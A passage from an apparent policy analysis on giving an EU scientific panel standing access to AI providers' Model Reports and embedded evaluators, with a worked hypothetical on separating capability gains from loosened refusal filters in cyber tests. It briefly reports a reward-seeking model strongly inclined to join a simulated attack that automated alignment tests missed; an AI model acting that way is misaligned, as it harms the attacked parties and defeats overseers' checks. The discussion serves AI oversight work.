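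That last point is the best argument for standing access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes it about outside evaluators rather than the panel, arguing that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do more embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but METR's three weeks at Anthropic support it.

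Still, people with full access also miss problems, as OpenAI did during the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of that attack, yet the company's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment. With standing access, the panel's chance of noticing a problem would depend on how much time its members have to look.

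Standing access could make the panel worse for two reasons. The panel's members have little time, and they could come to depend on the companies. A professor who spent several weeks a year at an AI company would get to know its staff, might want to use its models for research, and could become reluctant to lose either. Bak-Coleman's criticism of professional evaluators would then apply to the panel too.

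However, dependence comes mainly from the company's power to withdraw access, so a member with a legal right to read a Model Report in Brussels does not depend on the company. The burden also varies greatly, from reading two reports a year to working in OpenAI's offices.

The panel therefore has a good case for standing access to the Model Reports and incident notices the Office already holds. Without them, it will often not know when to trigger an inquiry, and letting a few members read each report would add little burden. Its case for a permanent place inside companies is much weaker, because professional evaluators can do that work better, as long as the panel learns what they find. This compromise won't satisfy anyone who thinks the Office is the main obstacle, since the documents would still come from the Office.

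### How a suspected rise in cyber capability would be handled

Suppose a provider releases a new model, and two panel members give it 20 hacking exercises (all the numbers here are invented). It completes 14, while the provider's previous model completed only 5. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but the new model may not be better at hacking, because the old model refused 12 of the exercises and the new one refused only 2. Of the exercises they attempted, the old model completed 5 of 8 (63%) and the new one 14 of 18 (78%), a gap that could easily be due to luck.

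The provider may therefore have built a more capable model or loosened its filters. It could tighten the filters again within days. An increase in capability would be more serious, because anyone who stole the model or got around its filters could still use that capability.

**Under the present rules**, the members could ask the Office to get the provider's results from tests without filters. In the earlier example, a fairly ordinary request took 85 days. They could instead propose an alert immediately, since either explanation might give reason to suspect a risk. If the panel took three weeks to draft and adopt the alert, the Office took two weeks to process it and another week to write to the provider, and the provider had three weeks to answer, the Office would have the results on day 63, though most panel members might never see them.

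**With automatic sharing**, the Office would normally have the Model Report by release day, and an assigned reader could have it within a week. The report should include any relevant tests that the provider ran without filters. If the old model passed 31% of those tests and the new one 34%, the filters would be the more likely explanation, and the members could suggest that the Office ask about them. If the new model passed 68% instead, the members could propose an alert in the second week with much better evidence. They would still depend on the provider's own tests, and a poorly designed test could miss a real jump.

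**With embedded evaluators who report to the panel**, the members might know before the release. The evaluators could run the same 20 exercises on the unfiltered model and ask the engineers whether anyone had changed the filters. But the provider could argue that the Act doesn't yet cover an unreleased model, so the panel might have strong evidence for several weeks before it could safely issue an alert. The evaluators would also have to be assessing cyber capability at the time. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and a team with that brief might never run the exercises.
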